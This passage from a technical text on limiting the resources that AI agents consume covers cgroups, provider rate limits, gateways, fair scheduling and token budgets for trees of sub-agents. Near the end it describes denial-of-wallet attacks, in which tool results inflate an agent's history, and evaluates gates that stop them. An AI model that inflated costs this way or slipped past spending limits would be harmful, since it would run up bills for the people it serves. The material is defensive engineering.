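Under the tighter cap, the kernel killed one low-priority process when AgentCgroup was off. With AgentCgroup on, it delayed the low-priority agents' memory requests 239 times, and the high-priority agent took 2.8% longer to finish.

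Survival differed by only one process, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would help. The test also used recordings, which cannot respond to messages, so it did not check whether agents would choose an action that uses fewer resources. The prototype needed changes to the Linux kernel that its maintainers had not yet accepted.

Two later comparisons were much less favourable to AgentCgroup, though both come from teams with competing designs. Zhang and colleagues ran batches of agents on a small virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. With AgentCgroup, the batches took 120.6 minutes on one benchmark and 293.4 on another, compared with 21.3 and 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent. On the second benchmark, running the agents with no special control took 43.4 minutes, including retries after crashes.

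Zhang and colleagues point out that slowing a process cannot free the memory it already holds. If several agents stop halfway through commands that need a lot of memory, there may be too little left for any of them to finish. This could explain at least part of the poor result.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, ran a version of AgentCgroup on a machine with 64 cores. Depending on the benchmark and model, 52 to 84% of tool calls took less than 10% longer than in a run with guaranteed resources. These results were close to those of simply admitting more agents than the machine could fully supply. But this version could not create a group for each tool call, which is the most distinctive part of AgentCgroup's design, so it applied its limits to the whole sandbox instead.

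### Delaying a tool call until there is room

TideSand, the system that Li and colleagues built, makes a tool call wait before it starts instead of slowing it once it is running. A proxy between the agent and the model holds back the response that contains the tool call until the machine has room. To the agent, this looks like a slow model. For processor time, the condition is

U + P + r ≤ 0.7 · C

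where *C* is the number of cores available, *U* is the number in use, and *r* is what the new call will probably need, judging from the agent's recent calls. *P* covers calls released in the last ten seconds that have not yet reached their expected use. With 56 cores, the ceiling is 39.2. If 28 cores are in use, recent calls may soon need 5 more and the new call needs 8, the total is 41 and the call has to wait.

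The distinction matters most for agents that take measurements. An agent trying to speed up a program may reject a good version because another workload on the machine slowed the test. Li and colleagues scored the same finished programs under different conditions. Scores on an overcommitted machine were on average 77% higher than in a run with reserved resources (standard deviation 278%). Under TideSand, they were on average 4% lower (standard deviation 14%). TideSand also completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved every agent's full allowance.

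Some interference remained. Programs on one machine also compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the processor. Li and colleagues found no good ready-made way to divide this bandwidth among them. Cgroups also cannot prevent the delays from shared kernel locks that Anjali and Swift measured.

### The reader and the payer on one machine

Suppose the firm's reader and payer share 4,000 MB of memory. The payer normally uses 200 MB but needs 900 MB during payroll. The reader normally uses 300 MB, but a huge attachment pushes it to 3,600 MB for a few minutes. If both peaks happen at once, the two agents need 4,500 MB, which is 500 MB more than they have.

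The firm could give the reader a fixed partition of 3,000 MB and the payer one of 1,000 MB. It could let both draw on a common pool and use processor shares to favour the payer. Or it could give the payer priority, so that a controller delays the reader's memory requests whenever the payer needs more.

| Arrangement | Attachment arrives while the payer is idle | Attachment arrives during payroll | Payroll starts while the reader holds 3,600 MB |
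| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed partitions | The kernel kills a reader process at 3,000 MB | The same, and payroll continues | The reader never gets this far |
| Common pool with processor shares | The reader finishes | Memory runs out, and the kernel may kill either agent's process | The same |
| Priority for the payer | The reader finishes | The reader stops at 3,100 MB and finishes after payroll | The kernel has to move 500 MB of the reader's data to disk or kill a process |

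Fixed partitions protect the payer in every case, but the reader can never process this attachment in one go, even at night. Processor shares do not help with memory. Under a common pool, the kernel usually kills a large process when memory runs out, so the reader is more likely to be killed, but the payer could be killed instead.

Giving the payer priority makes the best use of the machine as long as the payer gets its memory first. If the reader already holds 3,600 MB, delaying its next request frees no memory for the payer. The firm can mark the payer's processes so that the kernel never kills them, but the kernel would then kill the reader's processes if memory ran out. Priority can also cause a deadlock if the payer holds 900 MB while it waits for a figure from the attachment and the reader needs that memory to extract the figure.

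The firm would probably do best to keep the fixed partitions and cap the reader's individual commands at, say, 2,500 MB. Only the script that opens the attachment would then fail, and the reader could try again with 500 pages at a time. Fixed partitions waste some memory, but payroll no longer depends on which agent started first. They also reveal less about how busy the other agent is, as do fixed shares of the request allowance.

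### Work that these limits do not count

A cgroup counts only the work its own processes do on one machine. When the reader calls a model at an outside provider, the provider's hardware does the computing while the reader's processes wait. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with Haiku, which also ran on a provider's servers, the agents used an average of 13.2% of one core. A reader stuck in a loop of model calls could stay within every limit in this section and still use up the firm's request allowance or run up a large bill. To prevent this, the firm needs separate limits on requests and spending.

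Work can also move to another control group on the same machine. If one agent asks a database for a huge report, Linux charges most of the work to the database's group rather than the agent's. A cap on that group protects the rest of the machine, but the agent's query may still slow down another agent's. To prevent this, the database itself has to track and limit what each agent uses.

An agent that can start containers or rent cloud machines can exceed its local limits even more easily, whether or not anyone intends it. In Kubernetes, a ResourceQuota helps because it counts everything in the namespace, including containers started by an agent. The firm should not let agents change the quota or create workloads in other namespaces. For rented machines outside the cluster, the firm would have to set a limit with the cloud provider or withhold permission to rent them.

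## Limits on the rate of requests

The firm caps the reader at 60 requests a minute and the planner and payer at 20 each, which should keep a reader stuck in a loop from using up the account's whole allowance of 100. To enforce these caps, the firm has to decide what "60 a minute" means.

The simplest way to limit an agent's request rate is to count its requests and reset the count every minute. But an agent limited to 60 requests per minute could then send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. Allowing only one request per second would be too strict, because agents work in bursts.

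### Token buckets

The usual compromise is the token bucket. Its tokens are permissions to send, unrelated to the model's text tokens or to capability tokens. The bucket starts with *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second, up to a maximum of *B*. Each request takes one token. When the bucket is empty, the program that enforces the limit delays or refuses the request.

The requests sent in *t* seconds equal the tokens at the start, plus those added, minus those left over. The bucket held at most *B* at the start and gained at most *rt*, so

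requests in time t ≤ B + rt

Suppose the reader opens an email with 40 attachments and starts 40 requests at once. Its bucket is full and gains one token a second.

| Bucket size (B) | Requests sent immediately | Wait for the last request | Most requests in any minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 39 seconds | 61 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 seconds | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | None | 120 |

A large bucket suits the reader but allows twice the nominal rate for a minute. Bursts also add up across agents. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, notes that *N* senders with equal buckets can produce a burst *N* times as large as one sender's, but only if they all send at once. If the firm's buckets hold 10, 3 and 3 tokens, its agents can send 16 requests in the same instant.

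The provider may refuse some of these requests even though every agent is within its cap, because a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one per second, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The firm could send its combined traffic through a second, smaller bucket that delays requests instead of refusing them, and let the payer's requests go first.

### Requests, model tokens and concurrent calls

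One request may contain a single line and another a 300-page attachment, so providers also limit model tokens per minute. The limits apply separately, so a customer can exhaust one while barely using another. In OpenAI's example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each use up a limit of 20 requests a minute, even if the token limit is 150,000.

Token limits are harder to enforce because nobody knows in advance how much the model will write. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes one solution. At the start of a request, the service deducts the input tokens plus max_tokens, the longest answer the caller will accept, from the quota. It adjusts the deduction while the model writes and returns any unused tokens at the end. Output tokens can also count for more than input tokens in the final total, up to 15 times as much for some models.

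In AWS's example, each output token counts as 5 tokens against the quota, so a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and 1,000 output tokens uses 9,000 tokens of quota once it finishes. The initial deduction is 36,000 if max_tokens is 32,000, but only 5,250 if max_tokens is 1,250. A quota of 360,000 tokens a minute would therefore allow ten simultaneous requests at the higher setting and 68 at the lower one. Those 68 requests would eventually use 612,000 tokens, well over the quota, because the initial deduction doesn't multiply output tokens by 5. The lower setting makes better use of the quota when requests are spread out, but it limits bursts less reliably.

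Other providers count tokens differently. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so a high max_tokens does not use up the limit. OpenAI counts the larger of max_tokens and an estimate based on the length of the request, so an agent that sets max_tokens too high can use up a shared allowance on text the model never writes. Anthropic also normally excludes input read from the prompt cache, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute could process 10 million if 80% came from the cache.

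A limit on concurrent calls caps how many can be running at once. In the small open-source gateway DeltaLLM, a counter goes up when a request starts and down when it ends. If an agent may have *k* calls running and each takes *d* seconds, it can complete at most

60k / d calls per minute

An agent limited to five simultaneous calls can make 150 calls a minute if each takes 2 seconds, but only 10 if each takes 30. The limit therefore slows the agent automatically when the model server is overloaded and calls take longer. It doesn't protect the server from a long series of short calls, so it complements the other limits. The counter of active calls also needs a timeout, because a crash during a call could otherwise leave a place occupied forever.

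### Where the providers apply their limits

If the firm gives each agent its own API key, the agents usually still share an allowance. Google applies its limits to each project, not each key, and OpenAI applies them to organisations and projects. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft gives each customer subscription a quota to divide among deployments, which are the customer's own named copies of a model service.

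| Provider | Where the limit applies | How models share it | How the customer can divide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Organisation | Separate limits for most models; some older versions share one | Lower limits for individual workspaces |
| OpenAI | Organisation and project | Some model families share one limit | Separate projects |
| Google | Project | Limits vary by model | Separate projects |
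| Microsoft | Subscription, usually by region and deployment type | A separate quota for each model | A share for each deployment |

OpenAI lets customers set a monthly spending limit on a single key, as its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains, but rate limits still apply to the larger groups. If all three of the firm's agents use one project and the reader starts to loop, the payer will soon receive error 429, the standard web response for "too many requests".

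Some providers let the firm fix this without any software of its own. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, so the other workspaces always have at least 10,000 between them. The firm could put the reader and planner in workspaces capped at 60 and 20 requests. The caps must be on the agents that might use too much. Giving only the payer its own workspace would reserve nothing for it, because the other agents, without a cap, could still use the organisation's whole allowance.

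Running the payer on a different model would also give it a separate allowance, if the two models don't share a limit. Running it in a different region is becoming less dependable, because in 2026 Microsoft began moving quotas into pools that cover all of a subscription's regions, starting with two speech models.

Even a reserved share does not guarantee service. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not "guaranteed minimums", and Azure can temporarily lower a customer's effective limit when demand on its shared hardware is high. Providers also restrict how fast usage can grow. Anthropic lets an organisation exceed its highest recent usage per minute by up to a fixed amount. OpenAI advises customers above one million input tokens a minute to increase usage by at most 50% every 15 minutes, so growing from one million to four million would take four increases, or up to an hour.

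A small firm is unlikely to notice the limit on how quickly its usage can grow, but a large company's payroll agent might, since it does little for most of the month and then needs to make many requests at once. Anthropic calculates this limit for the whole organisation, so a sudden burst from another agent could presumably use up the increase that the payroll agent needed, even if both stayed within their workspace caps.

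### A gateway with a key for each agent

A gateway is a program that relays every model request from the agents to the provider. It gives the firm the same separation at any provider. The gateway keeps the provider's real key and issues each agent a virtual key that works only at the gateway. When a request arrives, the gateway identifies the agent by its virtual key and checks that agent's bucket. If the bucket has a token left, the gateway swaps in the real key and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses the request without sending it to the provider.

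As with any mediator, the firm has to block direct connections that would bypass the gateway. It also has to choose what the gateway counts by. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, lets operators cap requests and tokens per minute for each agent, according to its documentation, *Budgets, Rate Limits*. Microsoft's gateway can count by any property of the request that the operator chooses. One of Microsoft's examples counts by network address, which would put all the agents on one machine under a single cap. Counting by credential has the same problem when agents share one. When agents overloaded the package service in OpenAI's incident, a limit per credential could not have singled out the heaviest user.

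Providers change their limits, so a gateway with fixed limits can become too strict or too loose. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets a gateway look up the current limits at start-up and at regular intervals.

### Retries after a refusal

Most client software automatically tries again after a refusal. This is helpful when the shortage lasts a second, but several layers of software may each retry without taking the others into account. The number of attempts then multiplies:

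total attempts = (1 + n₁) × (1 + n₂) × …

where each *n* is the number of retries in one layer. Microsoft warns about a program that makes up to six attempts through a client library that retries twice by default. One call can thus become 6 × 3 = 18 requests. If the planner also starts the reader's task again twice after it fails, the total is 54.

Refused requests count toward the per-minute limit at both OpenAI and Azure, whereas in an ordinary token bucket they don't reduce the allowance. A reader that keeps retrying could therefore hold the shared allowance at zero while getting no work done. This is another reason for the firm's gateway to refuse the reader's excess requests before they reach the provider.

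The standard remedy is exponential backoff, which roughly doubles the wait after each failure. Waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds spread six attempts over 31 seconds. Each wait should include a small random delay, because agents that the provider refused at the same moment would otherwise all retry together. If the refusal includes a minimum wait, the client should respect it. The firm should also let only one layer retry and limit both the number of attempts and the total time.

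Some refused requests are not worth retrying. An organisation that reaches its monthly spending cap at Anthropic receives the same error number as for a rate limit, but without a suggested wait. Access returns only at the start of the next month or after Anthropic raises the cap, so the harness has to read the detailed error code before deciding whether to wait.

### Counting across several gateways

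If the firm runs several gateways that count usage separately, an agent can use the full limit at each one, as it can with single-payment tokens. Under Microsoft's policy, for example, an agent that uses two regional gateways, each capped at 5,000 tokens a minute, can consume 10,000 tokens a minute.

Gateways can instead exchange their counts every few seconds. Between exchanges, each one may spend the same remaining allowance. If *G* gateways all recorded *R* requests remaining at the last exchange, then, ignoring refills, they can admit up to

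(G − 1) × R

requests too many. With three gateways and 20 requests remaining, the excess is at most 40.

A shared database can keep an exact count if it checks and reduces the number in a single step. Otherwise, two gateways can both read "1 left" and both admit a request. The database adds a network round trip to each request, which is short compared with a model call of several seconds. The firm could instead give each of two gateways 30 of the reader's 60 requests. This never exceeds the limit, but the reader gets only half its allowance if all its traffic goes through one gateway.

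Token limits can fail even with a single gateway. Microsoft's gateway counts the tokens in an answer only when the answer arrives. If an agent has 10,000 tokens left and starts ten calls at once that each use 8,000, it exceeds its limit by 70,000 before the gateway starts refusing calls. Deducting the most tokens each call could use in advance, much as AWS does, would prevent this but would also refuse some requests that would have stayed within the limit.

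The firm also has to decide whether the gateway should admit requests without counting them (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed) when the count is unavailable. LiteLLM's overall spending cap fails open if the operator has not connected a database. The gateway logs a warning once at start-up and then serves requests past the limit.

The right choice depends on the agent. The firm could let the payer's model requests through during an outage, since a separate program still enforces the €5,000 daily limit on payments. The reader has no second check and its work can usually wait, so its requests should fail closed. As a compromise, the firm could give each gateway a small local bucket for emergencies.

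### Fair scheduling inside the model server

Fair queuing avoids the waste of fixed caps by giving an idle sender's share to senders that are waiting. A firm that runs its own model server can use fair queuing, but it needs a version that accounts for how much computation each request takes.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total for each client:

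cost = w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

Whenever the server has room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting client with the lowest total. It adds the input to that client's total when the request starts and the output as the model writes it, so it doesn't have to predict the answer's length. When an idle client returns, the scheduler raises that client's total to at least the lowest total among the clients already waiting. Otherwise, a client that had been idle for a month could monopolise the server until its total caught up.

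Suppose the weights are 1 for input and 2 for output. A reader request with 8,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 9,000 units, and a payer request with 1,000 and 250 costs 1,500. When both agents have a queue, the server will process about six payer requests for each reader request. Sheng and colleagues prove that the service two continuously waiting clients receive can differ by at most

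2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M)

where *L* is the longest permitted input and *M* is the number of tokens that fit into the batch of requests the server processes together. The bound does not grow with time, so a looping reader can delay the payer for a while but cannot starve it.

The Virtual Token Counter ignores the prompt cache. If the scheduler keeps switching between clients, the server may discard cached text that the next request could have reused. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that gives each client a quota of service. Among clients with quota left, it favors requests with more of their text already in the cache. It processed up to 2.87 times as much work as the Virtual Token Counter, but its fairness bound is looser because a client may have to wait while others use up their quotas.

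*Equinox* (2025) also considers how long each client waits and how efficiently the hardware runs. Since these are unknown until a request has finished, it predicts them. Compared with the Virtual Token Counter, it increased throughput by up to 1.3 times and reduced the wait for the first word of an answer by up to 60%. Because it relies on predictions, its results depend on how closely new traffic resembles the old.

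### When identities are cheap

All these methods give each identity a share, so anyone who can create more identities can get more shares. If the reader obtains ten keys and has requests waiting on all of them, a fair scheduler gives the payer one eleventh of the server instead of half. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. SAGA's request cap has the same weakness when a rule covers every agent at a company.

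Within one firm, the remedy is to set a shared limit that agents cannot raise by creating more keys or sub-agents. LiteLLM, for example, can apply one budget for a model across all of a user's keys. The firm could similarly put the reader and every sub-agent it starts under one cap, and issue keys only through a program that the agents do not control.

A public service cannot tell which accounts the same person controls, so it has to make new accounts slow or expensive to obtain. Model providers already do this. New organisations at Anthropic may start with reduced limits that rise as they build up a history. Google's highest tier requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment. Someone who wanted ten such accounts would have to spend $10,000 and wait a month, although the money would also buy $10,000 worth of service. These requirements deter casual abusers more than well-funded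 ones.

### Limits without names

Stronger identity checks reduce privacy. A health information service might want to cap each visitor's agent at 100 questions a day without being able to link the questions to a person, or even to one another.

Privacy Pass, a set of protocols from the IETF, separates the check from the use. An issuer checks the visitor, for instance through an account or a device, and signs a token without seeing it. One version uses a blind signature. The visitor's software picks a random token with hash *h* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *h·rᵉ*. The issuer applies its private key *d*:

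(h · rᵉ)ᵈ = hᵈ · r (mod n)

Here *n* and *e* are the issuer's public key. The software divides by *r* and is left with *hᵈ*, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. The service can check the signature and refuse a token that someone has already used. Even if the service compares records with the issuer, the token doesn't reveal whose it is, though network addresses or the questions themselves might.

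Each of these tokens works once, so a visitor would need 100 of them for 100 questions. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a proposed extension, would replace them with one credential. For each question, the visitor's software computes a tag:

tag = F(secret, context, i), with i between 0 and 99

The context could be the service's name and the date. The software sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it used a valid credential and a permitted value of *i*. Different values produce tags that look unrelated. After 100 questions, any further tag must repeat an earlier one, and the service refuses it. The context changes the next day, which gives the visitor a new set of tags. If the service runs on several servers, they need a shared record of used tags, for the same reason that gateways need a shared count.

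Rate-limiting nullifiers, which come from the Ethereum community, work without a central issuer. Each member of a group registers a value derived from a secret *a*, often with a deposit. In the simplest version, a member may send one message per time period. Each message includes a proof of membership and one point on a line:

y = a + b·x (mod p)

Each message reveals one point (*x*, *y*) on the line *y* = *a* + *bx* (mod *p*), where *a* is the member's secret, *b* depends on the secret and the period, and *x* is a hash of the message. One point reveals nothing about *a*, but a second message in the same period reveals another point on the same line, and two points determine the line. For example, if *p* = 23, *a* = 9 and *b* = 4, messages with *x* = 2 and *x* = 5 produce the points (2, 17) and (5, 6), from which anyone can calculate that *a* = 9. The group can then remove the member and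 take the deposit.

These designs are at different stages. Apple's devices have used basic Privacy Pass tokens since 2022, under the name Private Access Tokens. The IETF published the core Privacy Pass protocols as standards in 2024. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials were still an IETF draft in late 2025. Waku, a peer-to-peer messaging network, has run rate-limiting nullifiers on a public test network.

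Neither kind of credential limits how many identities one person can hold. A person with ten accounts at the issuer, or ten deposits in the group, gets ten allowances, and the anonymity makes it harder to notice that all ten belong to the same person.

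## Budgets for tokens and money across a tree of agents

A reader that stays within its limit of 60 requests a minute can still make 86,400 a day, and the firm pays for every one. To limit the bill, the firm also needs budgets for whole tasks. These budgets are hard to enforce for the same reason as token limits, and because one agent can start others that spend from the same account.

### How the cost of a task grows

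Each time an agent calls the model, its harness normally sends the whole history again, and the provider charges for all of it. Suppose the first input has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*. Leaving out the agent's own text, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over *N* calls as

total input = N · P + T · N(N − 1) / 2

If the reader starts with 2,000 tokens and every page it opens adds 3,000, the totals are:

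| Model calls | Input of the last call | Total input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29,000 | 155,000 |
| 20 | 59,000 | 610,000 |
| 40 | 119,000 | 2,420,000 |

Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. A prompt cache reduces the price without changing this pattern. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input.

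Sub-agents multiply token use again. If every agent hands parts of its task to three others, three levels of delegation produce 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. At 155,000 tokens each, they use 6.2 million tokens. A fourth level brings the total to 121 agents and almost 19 million tokens, although no agent has done anything unusual.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two of a research system's four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team had no budget and no live view of its costs, and learned of the problem from a $47,000 bill.

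### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Most documented overruns are much smaller. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and found 167 candidates. Khan kept the 110 that described a loss, a jump in token use or a specific fault, or in which a developer acknowledged the problem. Khan classes 63 as confirmed overruns, dating from 2023 to 2026. The other 47 are mainly requests for budget features and reports of missing safeguards that developers acknowledged.

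Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| An agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 |
| Users cannot see the costs properly | 22 |
| The context keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data keeps growing | 13 |
| The framework has no working budget | 12 |
| Sub-agents overspend together | 11 |
| The framework drops a setting before it reaches the provider | 6 |
| Images or other media use far more tokens than expected | 6 |

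These counts are rough. A second person who sorted the reports agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more on whether a report described a bug or requested a feature (0.84). The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, and Khan acknowledges that no single column of the published data reproduces it.

The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days because of a fault in how the program shortened long conversations. In another case, a component meant to summarise an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

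Khan does not estimate how common overruns are, because the search favoured projects that had reported them. Developers often fixed the bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which a fix arrived before someone had paid. This is unsurprising, since a working limit would rarely lead to a bug report.

### Limits checked between calls

Many existing controls act too late to enforce a budget exactly. Ye and Tan explain that a harness receives a call's token count only when the call ends. A check between calls can therefore prevent the next call but cannot stop the current one from exceeding the budget. If 95,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget are already used and the next call takes 12,000, the total reaches 107,000. Parallel calls can increase the excess, as they do with token rate limits.

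In one of their own tests, Ye and Tan gave a team of three research agents separate allowances within a shared budget and ran the team on 50 topics. One agent had a limit of 40,000 tokens, and the system halted it only after it had used 56,000. They report no violations of the shared budget, but this result appears to concern the allowances the system handed out, which never added up to more than the total.

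Khan tested five existing controls on an agent that had a budget of 2 cents and kept retrying a failed step. Three of them, from the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps. The other two, a cost-tracking add-on and LiteLLM's budget feature, counted money after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, though the runs were nearly identical by design, so 30 of them provide little more evidence than one would. The step limits failed because they take no account of price. In a related test with a smaller budget, spending under a step limit reached almost 14 times the cap.

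Late limits can still prevent a runaway task. Ye and Tan had a pair of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems, both with and without a token budget. The version with the budget had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and regular messages about what remained. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since average use was so far below 50,000 tokens, the budget itself probably contributed little to the reduction, which more likely came from the limit on rounds or the messages.

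### Reserve, run, settle, return

The repair is to set aside the most a call could cost before it starts, much as AWS does with its token quotas. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a gateway that handles each model call in roughly this way:

1. The gateway counts the input tokens, adds the longest answer the call may produce, and reserves the sum from the agent's budget. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call.
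2. It sends the call to the provider, which enforces the maximum length.
3. When the answer arrives, the gateway charges the agent for the tokens the call used, even if the call failed.
4. It returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

A reader call with 8,000 input tokens and an answer of up to 4,000 reserves 12,000. If the answer takes 1,000 tokens, the gateway charges 9,000 and returns 3,000. For a budget in money, the gateway multiplies input and output tokens by their separate prices. If the connection breaks and the gateway cannot determine how many tokens the call used, the reservation stays in place until it can. Releasing it early could let the agent spend the same tokens twice.

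Large reservations hold money that other calls could have used. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text, reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost and a median of 2.5 times. A version that adjusted to earlier calls had a median of 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

The method also relies on the provider. Khan warns that some reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning beyond the maximum answer length, sometimes 5 to 50 times as much as the visible text, so the firm would need to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning too. The provider's usage reports can be wrong. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing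 the count with the bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%, although 593 sessions still went over.

### When narrower permissions are not enough

Correct accounting for each agent does not limit what the group spends in total. Under the attenuation rule for capability tokens, a child's permission may be no wider than its parent's. Suppose the planner, with 100,000 tokens, starts five sub-agents and gives each a limit of 100,000. Every limit satisfies the rule, but together the five can spend 500,000. If each of them starts five more with the same limit, the 25 new agents can spend another 2.5 million.

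Delegation therefore has to move tokens out of the parent's budget instead of copying the limit. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. With reservations included, it becomes

S + R + G ≤ H

*S* is the amount spent and settled, *R* is the amount reserved for calls still running, *G* is the unspent remainder of all grants to agents, and *H* is the cap for the whole task. Chen and colleagues also record the tokens that no agent has received yet. Including these makes the two sides exactly equal, so checking the sum can reveal a bookkeeping error.

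Suppose the firm caps a task at 100,000 tokens. It grants 20,000 to the planner, 45,000 to the reader and 25,000 to the payer, and holds back the remaining 10,000. Each call by the reader reserves 12,000 tokens, and each call by the payer reserves 6,000.

| Event | Settled (S) | Reserved (R) | Unspent grants (G) | Not yet granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
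| The reader starts three calls at once | 0 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 10,000 |
| The payer starts one call | 0 | 42,000 | 48,000 | 10,000 |
| The reader asks for a fourth call and has to wait | 0 | 42,000 | 48,000 | 10,000 |
| The reader's three calls end, having used 9,000 each | 27,000 | 6,000 | 57,000 | 10,000 |
| The reader's fourth call starts | 27,000 | 18,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| The payer's call ends, having used 4,000 | 31,000 | 12,000 | 47,000 | 10,000 |

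Every row adds up to 100,000. The fourth call has to wait because the reader has only 9,000 unreserved tokens. A check of settled use alone would have admitted the call, because the reader's settled use was still zero. If the reader starts two sub-agents with 3,000 tokens each, its own grant shrinks by 6,000 and the total stays the same.

Ye and Tan suggest dividing a budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each part, or according to what the agents request, and holding back 10–15% for surprises. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens return to the common reserve.

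### Budgets that a program cannot copy

The rule fails if two calls can read the same balance before either reduces it. Khan built a remedy in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. In Khan's design, a budget is a value with a single owner. Splitting a budget destroys the original and creates two smaller ones. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away.

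Khan tested this with three sub-agents that called a model at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the versions with reservations set aside 31 units per call.

| Version | Total budget | Sub-agents that ran | Amount spent | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
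| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The locked counter, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and reduce the balance, kept to the budget as well as the Rust version did. In Rust, however, the faulty program does not compile, so safety does not depend on a programmer remembering the lock. For a single agent, Khan found that the Rust version had no advantage over a four-line Python counter.

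Both methods blocked work that would have fit within the firm's budget. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but the locked counter allowed only one, and the three-way split left each sub-agent with 20 units, too few to start.

In another test, Khan let four sub-agents draw on a common pool of 5 cents. They spent 4 cents, within the cap, but one made 11 of the 23 calls and another made only two. As with requests and memory, the firm's payer would need its own share of the budget.

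None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so most developers would need a locked counter. The Rust guarantee also covers only one running program. If agents run on several machines, they need a shared record, as rate limits do when a firm has several gateways.

### Denial of wallet through stored history

When a tool's result stays in an agent's history, the provider charges for it again on every later call. An outsider who controls the tool's results can exploit this to run up the bill, an attack called denial of wallet. Zhang and colleagues studied these repeated charges in 243 sessions with models from six families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call.

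For the 69 attack sessions with available prices, the median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. Nine ordinary sessions cost at most 2.5 cents each, but they used a different task, so the comparison is only rough. These sums are small for one session but would add up for a service that runs thousands of sessions a day.

Shortening an agent's history can save money. Zhang and colleagues used two providers to run 12 tasks in which tool results piled up and 12 that needed information from earlier steps. In the first group, keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarising old results. In the second, agents with summaries completed 10 of the 12 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other, but only two when old results were deleted. The summaries were generated by fixed rules, without extra model calls.

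Summaries do not limit how many more calls an agent makes, so Zhang and colleagues put four gates in the host, the program that decides whether to call the model again. The table gives their middle setting and the legitimate work each gate stopped.

| Gate | Stops the session when | Legitimate work stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | One input exceeds 20,000 tokens, or the session exceeds 50,000 | None of 1,050 runs (for a 20,000-token ceiling alone) |
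| Growth | The input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 and three times the first input | 2 of 1,050 runs |
| Depth | The agent exceeds five tool-using turns in a row, three tool calls in one turn or 15 in total | 60 of 60 tasks with 8–12 steps |
| Cost | The session has cost more than $0.10 | 9 of 24 long tasks |

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attack sessions, and the gates stopped all of them at the strict, middle and relaxed settings. The growth gate usually acted first. Recorded sessions cannot adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven sessions to test the individual gates, most of them with growth below the threshold. The other gates stopped those, at a cost of at most 10.5 cents. The gates also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

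The depth gate is the least usable of the four because it stopped every longer task at the sixth turn. A revised version applies the depth limit only when the history is also growing suspiciously. It stopped none of those tasks and still contained all 41 recorded attacks. With this revision, the cost gate stopped seven of the 60 tasks.

The fixed limit of 10 cents was wasteful in a different way. It interrupted nine tasks, each after nine of its ten steps, so the user paid for almost the whole task and got no result. Zhang and colleagues also tried raising the limit to 13 and then 16 cents as the host confirmed progress. Agents completed 22 of the 24 tasks with this schedule, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the larger allowance alone could explain the improvement.

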